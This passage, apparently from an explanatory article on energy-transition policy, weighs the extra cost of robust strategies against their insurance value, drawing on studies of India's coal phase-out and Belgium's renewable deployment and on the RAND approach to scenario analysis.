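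The three targets, and therefore the scores, also leave out concerns that matter to a government. Burton and colleagues say the justice implications of a phase-out need thorough study and that relying too heavily on solar could endanger grid stability. Elder and colleagues warn that a few hundred scenarios can look exhaustive when they are not, and a bar chart of success rates makes this mistake easy.

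### The cost of being robust

Critics can object that robustness is expensive. In the invented table, policy C costs 8 per cent more than A on average and three times as much when lead times are fast. It saves the government 38 in one future but gives up 41 in another. If slow lead times are unlikely, this is a bad trade, and an analyst who looks only at the worst case won't notice.

Coppitters and colleagues reply that the extra cost is a kind of insurance. In their study, deploying renewables quickly costs 28 billion euros (3 per cent) more than the cheapest plan if nothing goes wrong, but it keeps the transition feasible in another 12 per cent of futures.

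Whether the policy is worth its extra cost depends on how much damage a failed transition would do. If those 12 per cent were a true probability and the extra cost were the same in every future, the policy would break even at 233 billion euros of damage (28 / 0.12), about a quarter of the cost of the whole transition. The extra cost is smaller in difficult futures, which lowers this threshold. But the sampled futures are unusually harsh, so the true probability is probably below 12 per cent, which raises it.

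A robust policy does not always cost more. In Burton and colleagues' results for India, phase-outs have little effect on the average price of electricity, and an adaptive policy can avoid much of the expense by waiting to see which future occurs. Waiting has a drawback when the early decision matters most, as it does for Belgian solar panels.

A government also doesn't need a strategy that works in every possible future. The RAND team ended their analysis by describing what decision-makers would be betting on if they ignored the few futures in which the recommended strategy failed. Belgium would be betting that it will have either carbon capture or imported electrofuels by 2050. Coppitters and colleagues suggest ways to improve the odds, such as long-term contracts with exporting countries and a wider choice of suppliers.
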